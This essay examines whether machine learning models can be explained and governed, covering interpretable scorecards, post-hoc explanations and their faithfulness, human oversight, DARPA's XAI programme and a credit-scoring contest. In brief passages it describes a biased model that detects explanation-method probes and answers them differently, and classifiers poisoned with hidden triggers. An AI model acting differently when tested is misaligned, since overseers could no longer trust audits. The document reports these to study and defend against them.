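# Whether machine learning models can be made explainable and governable in practice

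## What it means to explain and to govern a model

Machine learning means building a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The resulting program, called a model, takes in facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns an output, such as a probability of default. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models, but the makers of a model often cannot say why it gave a particular output. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain these outputs.

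Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the need to explain AI systems back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with a built-in explanation component. They attribute the term XAI (explainable AI) to a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which wanted users to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. Legislators have since required explanation and human control by law, and a recurring objection is that such rules should wait until the tools to comply with them exist. Whether those tools exist depends a good deal on what we mean by explaining a model, and on whether we distinguish that from controlling it.

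### How a model comes out of data

A points score is among the simplest models, and anyone can calculate one by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that estimates whether a person leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. Two of its five lines each add a point for prior arrests, one adds a point for arrests under local ordinances, one adds a point for being 18 to 24 at release, and one subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A 45-year-old with no earlier arrests scores −1, and a 22-year-old with none scores 1. The total runs from −1 to 4 and corresponds to a risk of 11.9% at −1, 50.0% at 1, and 95.3% at 4. These percentages follow the logistic curve, risk = 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)).

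The card looks like the work of a committee, but an algorithm chose both the lines and the points. To fit a model is to search among many candidates for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. Rudin adds a price for size, so that the algorithm minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where size can be the number of lines or rules, and λ is the extra error one would accept in order to drop one of them. With λ at 0.01, a further line earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The algorithm behind the prison card measures error slightly differently, with a function that rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct guesses. According to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), risk scores of this general type make up most of the scoring systems now in use in medicine, criminal justice and credit.

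Without the penalty on size, the search can produce a much larger model. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. In one common kind of ensemble, the algorithm fits a first tree, fits a second to the errors the first one left, continues in the same way, and adds up the results. With a thousand trees of three questions each, one applicant's score is the sum of a thousand numbers, reached through three thousand answers. Every step can be inspected, but nobody can hold the sum in mind or say offhand what income contributed to it, because income may appear in hundreds of the trees, each time with different questions.

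A neural network is even harder to read. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the model learns its own features in the process. In an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though no programmer wrote a rule for either. The networks behind chatbots have billions of weights. Even a complete printout of them would explain almost nothing, since no single weight stands for a debt or a missed payment. Even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why such models behave as they do, according to a passage of the same report quoted in Computer Weekly.

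Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Disclosure remedies secrecy, but complexity needs a different remedy. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Rudin judges from the documentation that it would be an interpretable model if the company released it. Publishing a neural network's weights, by contrast, would leave it about as hard to understand as before.

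### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model is one simple or constrained enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls such models "self-interpretable", meaning that the model is itself the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model. Many of these methods need no access to the inside of the model and work only from the pattern of its inputs and outputs. Some use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a refused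 loan applicant learns that the system would have approved the loan if their income had been $200 higher.

An explanation can also cover either a single decision (a "local" explanation) or the whole model (a "global" one). The prison card provides both, because its five lines are the whole model and going through them for one person shows how that person's total was reached. A black box needs a separate explanation for each. The applicant's $200 doesn't show how the lender treats anyone else, and a chart of how income affects the average applicant may be wrong for this one.

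Interpretability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A points score with a thousand lines would have the right form but be useless. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the full version overloaded them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a component of language models that gives some input words more weight than others. Researchers had read those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning. This warning applies less to a five-line sum, where the reader sees the entire computation, than to a large model with one legible part.

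### Faithful or merely convincing

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with reasons, and assumes those reasons are the model's own.

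People cannot detect the problem by looking at the explanation, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need one. Checking whether users perform better does not help either, as a thought experiment from the same paper shows. Suppose a system highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its answer, but picks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will soon learn to trust the highlighted words and distrust the highlighted punctuation, so their results will improve even though none of the highlights show how the system reached its answer.

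Rudin argues against post-hoc explanations on the grounds that they cannot be fully faithful to the model. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a copy of it, and the black box would be unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader does not know which. Even an explanation that agreed with the model on all outputs could misdescribe how the model produced them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in US data, so a rule based on race could reproduce many predictions of a model that never uses race, and give a defendant a false account of what the model did.

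The argument is strong against simplified copies of a whole model. It seems weaker against a counterfactual about one decision, such as the claim that an applicant with a higher income would have got the loan. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by changing the income figure and running the case again. But a counterfactual can be exactly true and still omit nearly everything about the model, so whoever gives the explanation can choose which truths to disclose. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant about income and job tenure but withholds the equally true counterfactual that a man would have got the loan. Explanations can also be made deliberately deceptive. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a biased model detects the artificial test inputs that an explanation method sends and answers them differently from real cases.

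Researchers have partial tests of faithfulness. In one, called erasure, they delete the words or data that the explanation ranks as most important and see whether the output changes. But each test rests on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary by task or model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be faithful everywhere. They propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input, a question that someone deploying a system could hope to answer.

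### Who asks, and what each needs

Four kinds of people ask for explanations: the developer who builds the model, the operator who works with its outputs, the person affected by a decision, and the regulator (here including judges and auditors). Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort them by what they know. Developers know the technology but little about medicine or banking, while doctors and bankers know their own field but little about the technology. Auditors know something of both, and patients and customers usually know little of either. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a study of European legal requirements, identifies the same four groups and considers how much time each has.

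| Audience | Purpose | Time | What tends to suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find faults and improve the model | Ample | Technical detail, mostly about the whole model |
| Operator | Decide whether to rely on this output, or whether to intervene | Often very little | A few essentials about the case at hand |
| Person affected | Understand the decision, contest it, do better next time | Ample, after the decision | Plain reasons or a counterfactual for one decision |
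| Regulator | Check legality, fairness and performance | Ample, usually after the event | Documentation of the whole model, plus reasons in single cases |

One explanation rarely serves all four audiences. Martens and colleagues point out that detail useful to developers may overwhelm end-users, and that a version simple enough for end-users may not satisfy a regulator. The audiences' interests also conflict. When a bank gives an applicant a counterfactual explanation, such as that they need to earn more than $3,000, it also discloses its threshold.

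In practice, explanation methods have helped developers most. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used these methods, mostly to help their own engineers check models. The organisations struggled to give explanations to end-users, partly because of privacy risks, and many were unclear about what the explanations were for.

People disagree about how much explanation the person affected by a decision needs. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, argues for a modest standard. It says a refused mortgage applicant needs the main reasons, to check the facts behind them and improve the next application, but not every factor and its weight, which a human loan officer couldn't supply either. The comparison is fair, since Phillips and colleagues' review of the psychology research found people's accounts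 of their own decisions largely unreliable. But it only justifies giving less detail. The reasons given must still be faithful to the decision, because a short list helps the applicant only if those really were the main reasons.

### Governing is a separate matter

A model is governable if the people responsible for it can monitor it, stop it and correct it. The US Department of Defense lists "governable" among its principles for AI. Being able to govern a model is different from being able to explain it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively. The person must be able to change the system or its effects (causal power) and know enough to tell when and how to act (epistemic access). They also need self-control, which can fail when the job is so dull that their attention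 drifts, and the intention to do the job properly.

Someone can have causal power over a system or knowledge of how it works without having both. A worker beside a factory robot can press the stop button without knowing how the robot's software plans a movement. Students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly from their schools' past results. The formula was easy to understand and set off protests, but understanding it gave no student the power to change a grade. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores whatever the overseer does, which provide human oversight only on paper.

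The separation is not complete, because someone has to know when to stop the model. How much they must know depends on the task. An alarm and a safe way to shut down may be enough for stopping. Correcting the model usually takes more, since the people responsible have to find out whether the fault lies in the data, the model, or its use on cases it was never meant for. Stopping can also do harm, since a hospital that switches off a faulty warning system may be left with no warnings at all. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) turns the same four conditions into advice for designers of the screens overseers use, on the view that people oversee better when they find the work meaningful and can master it.

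### Four questions about feasibility

Claims that explanation is or is not "feasible in practice" can therefore be about different things, so it helps to ask four questions about each case.

1. Does a method exist that produces an explanation for this kind of model?
2. Is the explanation faithful to what the model computed?
3. Does it help the people who use it to do what they need to do?
4. Can they act on it, by contesting, overriding, stopping or correcting the system?

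All but one of Phillips and colleagues' principles correspond closely to the first three questions. The remaining principle, that a system should recognise cases outside its competence, is useful to an operator but gives the operator no power. The fourth question comes from governance and applies Sterz and colleagues' concept of causal power to each audience in turn.

The answers can differ within a single case. For the prison card, a method exists and the explanation is faithful, because the card is the whole computation. Only a trial with judges could show whether it helps them decide better. A judge can act on the explanation by departing from the score, and an agency can act on it by redrawing the card. The card uses only age and past arrests, so the person being scored can dispute an error in the arrest record but can't change anything else.

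## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA's programme on explainable AI began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. Its first manager, David Gunning, had presented the plan to possible bidders in the summer of 2016. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) divided the work into explainable models, the interfaces that present explanations, and the psychology of explanation. DARPA therefore paid for both new methods and experiments with their intended users.

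In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe two of the end users who were to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One is an intelligence analyst who must decide which items to report after software flags suspicious activity in large amounts of video and text. The other is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and must decide which tasks to leave to it.

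The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation that only raises trust does harm whenever the system is wrong. To trust a system appropriately, a user needs a good mental model of when it succeeds and when it fails. Managing the system received less attention. Gunning and Aha write that explanations would "perhaps" let users correct the system's mistakes, and the evaluation plan listed correctability as "extra credit".

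### An assumed trade-off and three strategies

DARPA assumed that there was a tradeoff between accuracy and explainability. A chart from the programme placed deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) at the accurate but unexplainable end, and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", and it plots no measurements, but it shaped the programme. If developers had to trade one quality for the other, DARPA could help them most by funding a range of methods, so that they could choose the balance each job required.

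Evidence from credit scoring, among other fields, counts against a general trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and some of the programme's teams found that work on explanation could raise accuracy. In *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, Turek, the programme's second manager, gives the example of Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley. It uses an explanation method to find the evidence in an image behind a network's first guess, compares that with the evidence the network relied on in training, and corrects the guess if necessary. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These modest gains don't quite refute the chart, since the underlying network remained as hard to interpret as before.

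The programme pursued three technical strategies.

- **Interpretable models**, such as lists of rules or diagrams of causes, take the place of a black box.
- **Deep explanation** keeps the neural network but alters it, or adds to it, so that it produces explanations along with its outputs.
- **Model induction** treats any model as a black box, feeds it varied inputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

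Model induction is open to Rudin's objection that a simplified copy must be wrong somewhere. Deep explanation can have a similar weakness. One version trains a second network to write explanations, much as other networks write captions for photographs, without identifying what the first network's internal features mean. The explanations may therefore not describe the first network's computation. Raytheon BBN, a defence contractor, tried to fix this by matching individual units in the network to concepts such as "wheels" and "handlebars", then building the explanation from whichever units were active.

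### Eleven teams, a group of psychologists and an evaluator

DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems. Five worked on data analytics (the analyst's problem), three on autonomy (the operator's problem), and three on both.

| Lead organisation | Problem | Approach to explanation |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Highlighted image regions and written reasons |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained model, turned into a causal story |
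| UCLA | Both | A dialogue about the parts, causes and purposes behind a decision |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Expert labels for features inside a game-playing program |
| PARC | Autonomy | A drone's flight path, split into segments and explained in agreed terms |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Descriptions of behaviour, and the training data behind a choice |
| SRI International | Data analytics | Visual evidence shown beside a written justification |
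| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Named concepts, similar past cases and rejected alternatives |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analytics | Probabilistic logic models that users can inspect and correct |
| Texas A&M University | Data analytics | A simple model trained to mimic a deep one |
| Rutgers University | Data analytics | Training examples chosen to teach the user what the model infers |

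A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA asked it to summarise existing theories, turn them into a computational model of how explanation works, and check that model against the developers' results. A working model might have let developers estimate how an explanation would affect users before running a trial.

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the systems. Its framework called for each team to compare four conditions: the explainable system with its explanations, the same system without them, the same system with only some of them, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparison with the standard system shows whether making a model explainable has reduced its accuracy.

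The framework measured explanations in five ways:

1. how well they met criteria for a good explanation;
2. how satisfied users were with them;
3. how well users understood the system, including whether they could predict what it would do;
4. how well users performed the task;
5. whether users knew when to rely on the system and when not to.

Faithfulness is not listed as a separate measure. The closest measure is under satisfaction, where users rated how accurate they thought the explanation was. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, users cannot judge that. Testing how well users predict the system's behaviour is a partial substitute, because someone misled by a false explanation will often predict badly.

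### What changed between plan and outcome

DARPA had planned for the teams' second-phase tests to use one of two common problems set by the evaluator. It dropped that requirement because trying many approaches in many fields seemed more valuable. This left the programme unable to tell which approach was best. For example, if a driving simulator study and a chest X-ray study both favour explanation, a reader still can't tell whether deep explanation works better than model induction.

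The programme's managers called the computational model of explanation "a bridge too far", and the psychologists produced a descriptive model instead. In this model, an explanation changes the user's mental model, a better mental model may improve performance, and both affect whether the user trusts the system appropriately. Experimenters can use the model to decide what to measure at each step, but not to predict the result, so they still have to test every new explanation with people.

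A team of evaluators led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory developed a system for scoring the quality of the programme's user studies. It scores a study's design, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. A high score means that the study was a sound test of an explanation, whether or not the explanation worked.

### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 (85%) worked alone, many of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The scale was unusual for the field. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey's estimate that 95% of papers on explainable AI concentrate on the accuracy of algorithms rather than on meaningful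 human use. However, DARPA's intended users were trained analysts and operators. An officer who has to answer for a decision may read an explanation quite differently from an online worker with nothing at stake.

According to Turek's summary, users prefer decisions with explanations to decisions alone. Explanations improve users' performance only if the task is hard enough for help to matter. They help more when the AI is wrong, and they are especially valuable in unusual cases. But reading them takes mental effort, which can make performance worse. Turek adds that measurements can change over time, so one short session may not show how people will use a system after months of practice.

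The pattern makes sense if explanations mainly help users check the AI's answers. Users don't need to check answers on easy tasks, and checking changes nothing when the AI is right. Explanations would then help mostly when the AI is wrong, which is rare in a good system, but they take up the user's attention every time. Whether they are worth having would depend on how often the system errs and how serious each error is, as well as on how good the explanations are.

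Turek's last finding was that "advisability", the ability of a system to take advice from its user, raised trust significantly beyond what explanations achieved alone. The evidence comes from Berkeley's driving experiments.

### Two experiments

Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, built CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) under a contract that the company values at close to $8 million. CAMEL looks inside a trained model for traces of concepts that a person would recognise. It then adds or removes each concept and records how the model's behaviour changes. It uses the results to build a causal model, and turns the relevant part into a short narrative for the user.

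The team first tried this on a model that detects pedestrians in photographs, in a study with 22 participants. The explanations increased participants' trust in and acceptance of the system, but did not make them better at predicting what it would do. This is a doubtful success by DARPA's own standard, because the added trust did not come with better understanding.

The larger test used StarCraft II, a computer game in which players command armies in real time. *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the team's entry in the programme's public toolkit, XAITK, describes a custom map on which a squad of marines defends a central base. The human player can either command the squad or hand it to an AI. After each episode, CAMEL gives the causes of the AI's actions as narrative statements in an "after action review", the military's term for a discussion of what happened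 and why. The design suits DARPA's question about delegation well, because the player chooses whether to delegate and can use the review to decide.

Charles River reports that its evaluation of CAMEL supported all the major hypotheses, and that participants rated the explanations highly and found them usable and useful. However, Charles River was evaluating its own product, and the ratings deserve less weight because the earlier pedestrian study produced favourable opinions without better predictions.

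*Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) presents a driving model that takes advice and puts what it detects into words before it acts. One network labels each part of the camera image with a category such as road, car or pedestrian area. A second part writes an observation, such as "the road is wet". A third turns it into a command, such as "slow down". A controller then uses the command and the image to plan the car's path for the next three seconds.

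The advice consists of rules that link an observation to an action. The model learned them from more than 77 hours of US driving video, for which online workers had described what each driver did and explained why, as a driving instructor might.

This design improves on most written explanations because the text command feeds into the controller and can affect where the car goes. The command only partly explains the car's path, however, because the controller also uses the image directly.

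Kim and colleagues measured how far the planned path lay from the one the human driver took. The comparison model, which received only simple commands such as "turn" or "merge", had a median error of 1.35 metres. Adding the learned advice reduced it to 0.81 metres, and adding the image-labelling network reduced it further to 0.65. These figures are for models that also received the car's current speed. Without the speed, the error fell from 2.28 metres to 2.14 with the advice and then to 1.93 with the network, so the advice made much less difference.

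The team then moved the model into a driving simulator, where it failed to stop at a red light in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. When the researchers told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", it failed less often. The result shows that a person can correct the model from outside, but not that the model had become better at detecting a red light in the rain, since the advice supplied the fact it had missed.

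The trust experiment, described in the supplemental material to the same paper (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020), had only 20 participants, recruited online and split into two groups of ten. One group saw only how the car behaved. The other also saw its written explanations, a map of where its attention lay, and its behaviour before and after it received advice. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 5. The explanations raised trust slightly, and seeing the car accept advice raised it significantly more.

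Ten people per condition is weak evidence for a conclusion about AI systems in general. The people who saw the car take advice also saw it drive better afterwards, so either could have raised their trust. They may have been right to trust it more, but a trust rating cannot show whether they knew when it would fail next. Even so, taking advice seems to me the programme's most promising idea for governing AI systems, because it lets users change what a system does.

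### Liking an explanation and doing better with it

Many of these results concern what people thought of an explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such opinions predict performance. They also tested the "proxy task", a common shortcut in which participants predict the AI's answer instead of making the decision the AI is supposed to help with. DARPA's framework used such predictions to measure understanding.

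Participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each plate's nutrients, and the researchers set it to be wrong on a quarter of the plates. Each explanation either showed four plates the AI classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind for half of the plates.

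In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true answer and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
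| Real decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decision: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's answer preferred the similar plates, while people who had to make the decision preferred the list of ingredients. A developer who relied on the proxy task would therefore have chosen the explanation that real users liked less. Asking the real users would have led to a worse mistake, because the list of ingredients, which they trusted more, made them much more likely to accept a wrong answer.

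Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the difference. People asked to predict the AI's answer have to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the answer. A further study supports this view. In it, 11 people made the real decision while describing their thoughts aloud, which probably forced them to think harder, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task.

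Explanations helped overall. Participants got 46% of the answers right without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who copied all its answers would have done about as well as the people given explanations. The study is limited because its participants were online workers judging food with a simulated AI. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

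*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* compared how accurately people made decisions when they worked alone, when they saw an AI's prediction, and when they also saw an explanation of that prediction. Seeing the prediction tended to improve accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanation improved it further.

Nourani and colleagues, who included members of DARPA's team at the University of Texas at Dallas, tested how inaccurate explanations affect people using a system that recognises activities in video. People given inaccurate explanations performed worse than people given accurate ones or none. A team that can't verify that its explanations are faithful may therefore do better to leave them out.

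### What the programme delivered

The programme's most tangible product is the XAI Toolkit, a public collection of software, papers and lessons from the teams. Some of the tools have uses beyond explanation. Carnegie Mellon's helps people detect "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated detectors. The work was a collaboration with TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. The tool fits the pattern described in the Brookings article, where explanation methods mostly help the engineers who check models.

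The programme's evaluation methods may outlast its software. When the programme began, a developer could call a system explainable because it produced heat maps or sentences. The framework and scoring system set the harder test of whether a particular group of people understood the system or did their work better because of it.

The programme's managers acknowledged that it had not found a general solution. In 2021, a system that could adapt its explanations to each user was still well beyond the state of the art. Individual teams had the same difficulty. Oregon State's researchers compared four combinations of two kinds of explanation and found that none was clearly best.

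The programme showed that explainable AI is feasible in a weak sense, since it produced explanations for image classifiers, game-playing programs and driving models. Evidence for the stronger claim, that explanations reliably help people manage a system, is patchy and depends on the task. An organisation that wants such explanations should expect to test them on its own users, doing their own work, and to measure how they perform when the system is wrong.

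### What followed

Turek's slides already discuss how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, such as a choice between several bad options in an emergency. The proposal was to give experienced people and a machine the same scenarios and score how closely their choices match. This approach judges a system by its behaviour and needs no explanation of how it works.

Another DARPA programme, CLARA, returns to models with a readable structure by combining machine learning with rule-based reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists possible applications such as supply chain planning and medical decisions for patients with several conditions. Proposals were due in April 2026.

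The programme's most direct successor is AI Forge. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told DARPA to lead a programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA launched AI Forge in response, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. In January 2026 it brought eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to a workshop, where they agreed on the main research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in June, sets out those problems.

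The report states that "interpretability methods do not currently scale." It says that many current methods show only that some feature mattered to an output, while military users need to know which internal mechanism caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. It also warns that automating explanations could produce fluent but unfaithful accounts and lead people to trust a system too much. Two of its five interpretability problems concern failures that build up over many steps. AI agents plan and use software tools on their own, so explaining their behaviour means explaining why they took a whole sequence of actions. The 2017 programme had only begun to study that in games and simulators.

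AI Forge also treats control as a separate line of research, including how to confine an agent and how to correct it while it is running. The earlier programme had counted correction as extra credit.

So far AI Forge has produced a research agenda and begun to set up an organisation. NSF announced that a nonprofit would run a forum of universities, companies and government bodies, starting in summer 2026. The programme's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses from universities to a request for information. It still says the programme "will establish" the forum, and lists no funded projects or research results.

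## A credit scoring contest: can a simple model match a complex one?

DARPA planned its programme assuming that developers must give up some accuracy to get a model people can understand. A 2018 contest, held during the programme, offers a way to check this on real loans. FICO, the US company known for its credit scores, ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and academics from Berkeley, Oxford, Imperial, UC Irvine and MIT, according to the trade news site insideARM.

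*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest data. FICO supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the value of their house. Each came with 23 facts from credit bureau records, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts and the share of them never paid late. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years of opening the account. About half of the borrowers did. All the applicants came from a group already screened as risky, by a rule that FICO did not supply, so the results may not carry over to ordinary borrowers.

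Accounts differ on what FICO asked entrants to do. Rudin, whose team at Duke University entered, writes that FICO told them to create a black box and explain it afterwards. The abstract of a later article on the contest, reproduced in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, says that one team "did not follow the rules" and sent in an interpretable model. But FICO announced that it had asked for models with both high accuracy and explainability, and NYU Tandon, another entrant's university, gives the same account in *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. The Duke team's own contest paper falls between these accounts. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) recall that the guidelines asked for explanations of the model and of single predictions but did not require that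 people be able to read the model itself, so the team seems to have gone against an expectation more than a rule.

The team expected most algorithms to perform about equally well because each of the 23 variables already meant something to a lender, so a black box would gain nothing. The team also doubted that FICO would want to publish a readable model even if one existed, and wrote that it may have served FICO's customers better than FICO.

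### A score in two layers

The Duke model sorts the variables into ten groups, called subscales, with one to four variables in each. One subscale covers late payments, for example, and another the length of the credit history. Each subscale is a small scorecard that adds up the applicant's points on its variables and converts the total into an estimate of the risk of default. A final formula combines the ten estimates.

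risk from subscale k: rₖ = σ(bₖ + points earned in subscale k)

final risk: r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same logistic curve that converts the prison card's points into risks. The algorithm learns the constants b, the weights α and the points from past loans.

The model assigns points in steps, and more points mean higher predicted risk. One variable, the "external risk estimate", is a summary score on which higher means safer. An applicant gets 0.768 points if the estimate is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64. Everyone with a recorded value also gets −1.094 points. The algorithm cannot assign negative points to any of the four steps, so a worse estimate can never lower the predicted risk. FICO had asked for this property, called monotonicity, on several variables. Without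 it, a model might treat a longer credit history as a danger, and an applicant could be refused a loan for a reason that makes little sense.

Suppose an applicant, Maya, has an external risk estimate of 72. Two of the steps apply, so she earns 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269 points. Adding the subscale's constant of about −0.289 gives a total of −0.020, so the risk from this subscale is 0.495. The constant is inferred from the Duke team's published example, in which 1.799 points give a risk of 81.9%. The table completes the calculation for a simplified model with three subscales, in which all the other numbers are invented.

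| Subscale | Maya's record | Points plus constant | Risk | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 72 | 0.269 − 0.289 = −0.020 | 0.495 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Late payments | 92% of accounts never late (0.6); last late payment five months ago (0.8) | 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.750 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Length of credit history | Accounts eight years old on average (0.2) | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 0.401 | 2 | 0.80 |

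The contributions add up to 4.04. Adding the final constant of −3.5 gives 0.54, and σ(0.54) is a 63% risk of default. Late payments contributed the most. If Maya's last late payment were old enough to earn no points, that subscale's risk would fall to 0.574, its contribution to 1.72 and the final risk to 50%. A loan officer could do all these calculations on a pocket calculator.

The real model is longer, with ten subscales and several steps for most variables, and nobody could keep it all in mind. It is still interpretable because a reader can follow any part of it to the end. The team built a web page that displays the whole calculation and lets readers click on each subscale to open it. For one sample applicant with a 95.2% risk, the page shows late payments and a short credit history as the two largest contributions.

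The page also offers shorter explanations. For example, an applicant might read that the model predicted high risk for all 700 past cases with an external risk estimate of 63 or less and card balances of at least 73% of their limits. Chen and colleagues call such statements "summary-explanations" because they describe a pattern in the model's predictions without reproducing its arithmetic. Readers can still look up the arithmetic, which a post-hoc explanation of a black box does not allow.

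### A tie, and what produced it

Accuracy is the share of applicants that a model classifies correctly. Lenders often care more about how well a model ranks applicants by risk, since they can choose their own cut-off for approval. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Rudin's slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, give these results.

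| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best black box on each measure (boosted trees; a two-layer neural network) | 73% | 0.80 |
| Duke's two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| IBM's entry, which won first prize | 71.8% | 0.62 |

The IBM team's AUC is surprisingly low. If a model only answers yes or no, its AUC is the average of its success rates on defaulters and on repayers. The two groups were about equal in size, so that average is close to the accuracy, and IBM's yes-or-no answers should have given an AUC of about 0.72. The lower figure probably reflects how someone turned the entry into a ranking, so accuracy is the fairer comparison, and IBM trailed by only two points on accuracy.

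FICO awarded first prize to the team whose explanations scored best in a test, regardless of either number. The test measured how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction, and how long they took to read. According to Rudin's slides, IBM's entry consisted of six questions, so it must have been quick to read. Duke received a separate FICO Recognition Award. The contest tested the explanations on experts, so it provides no evidence about whether a refused applicant would understand either model.

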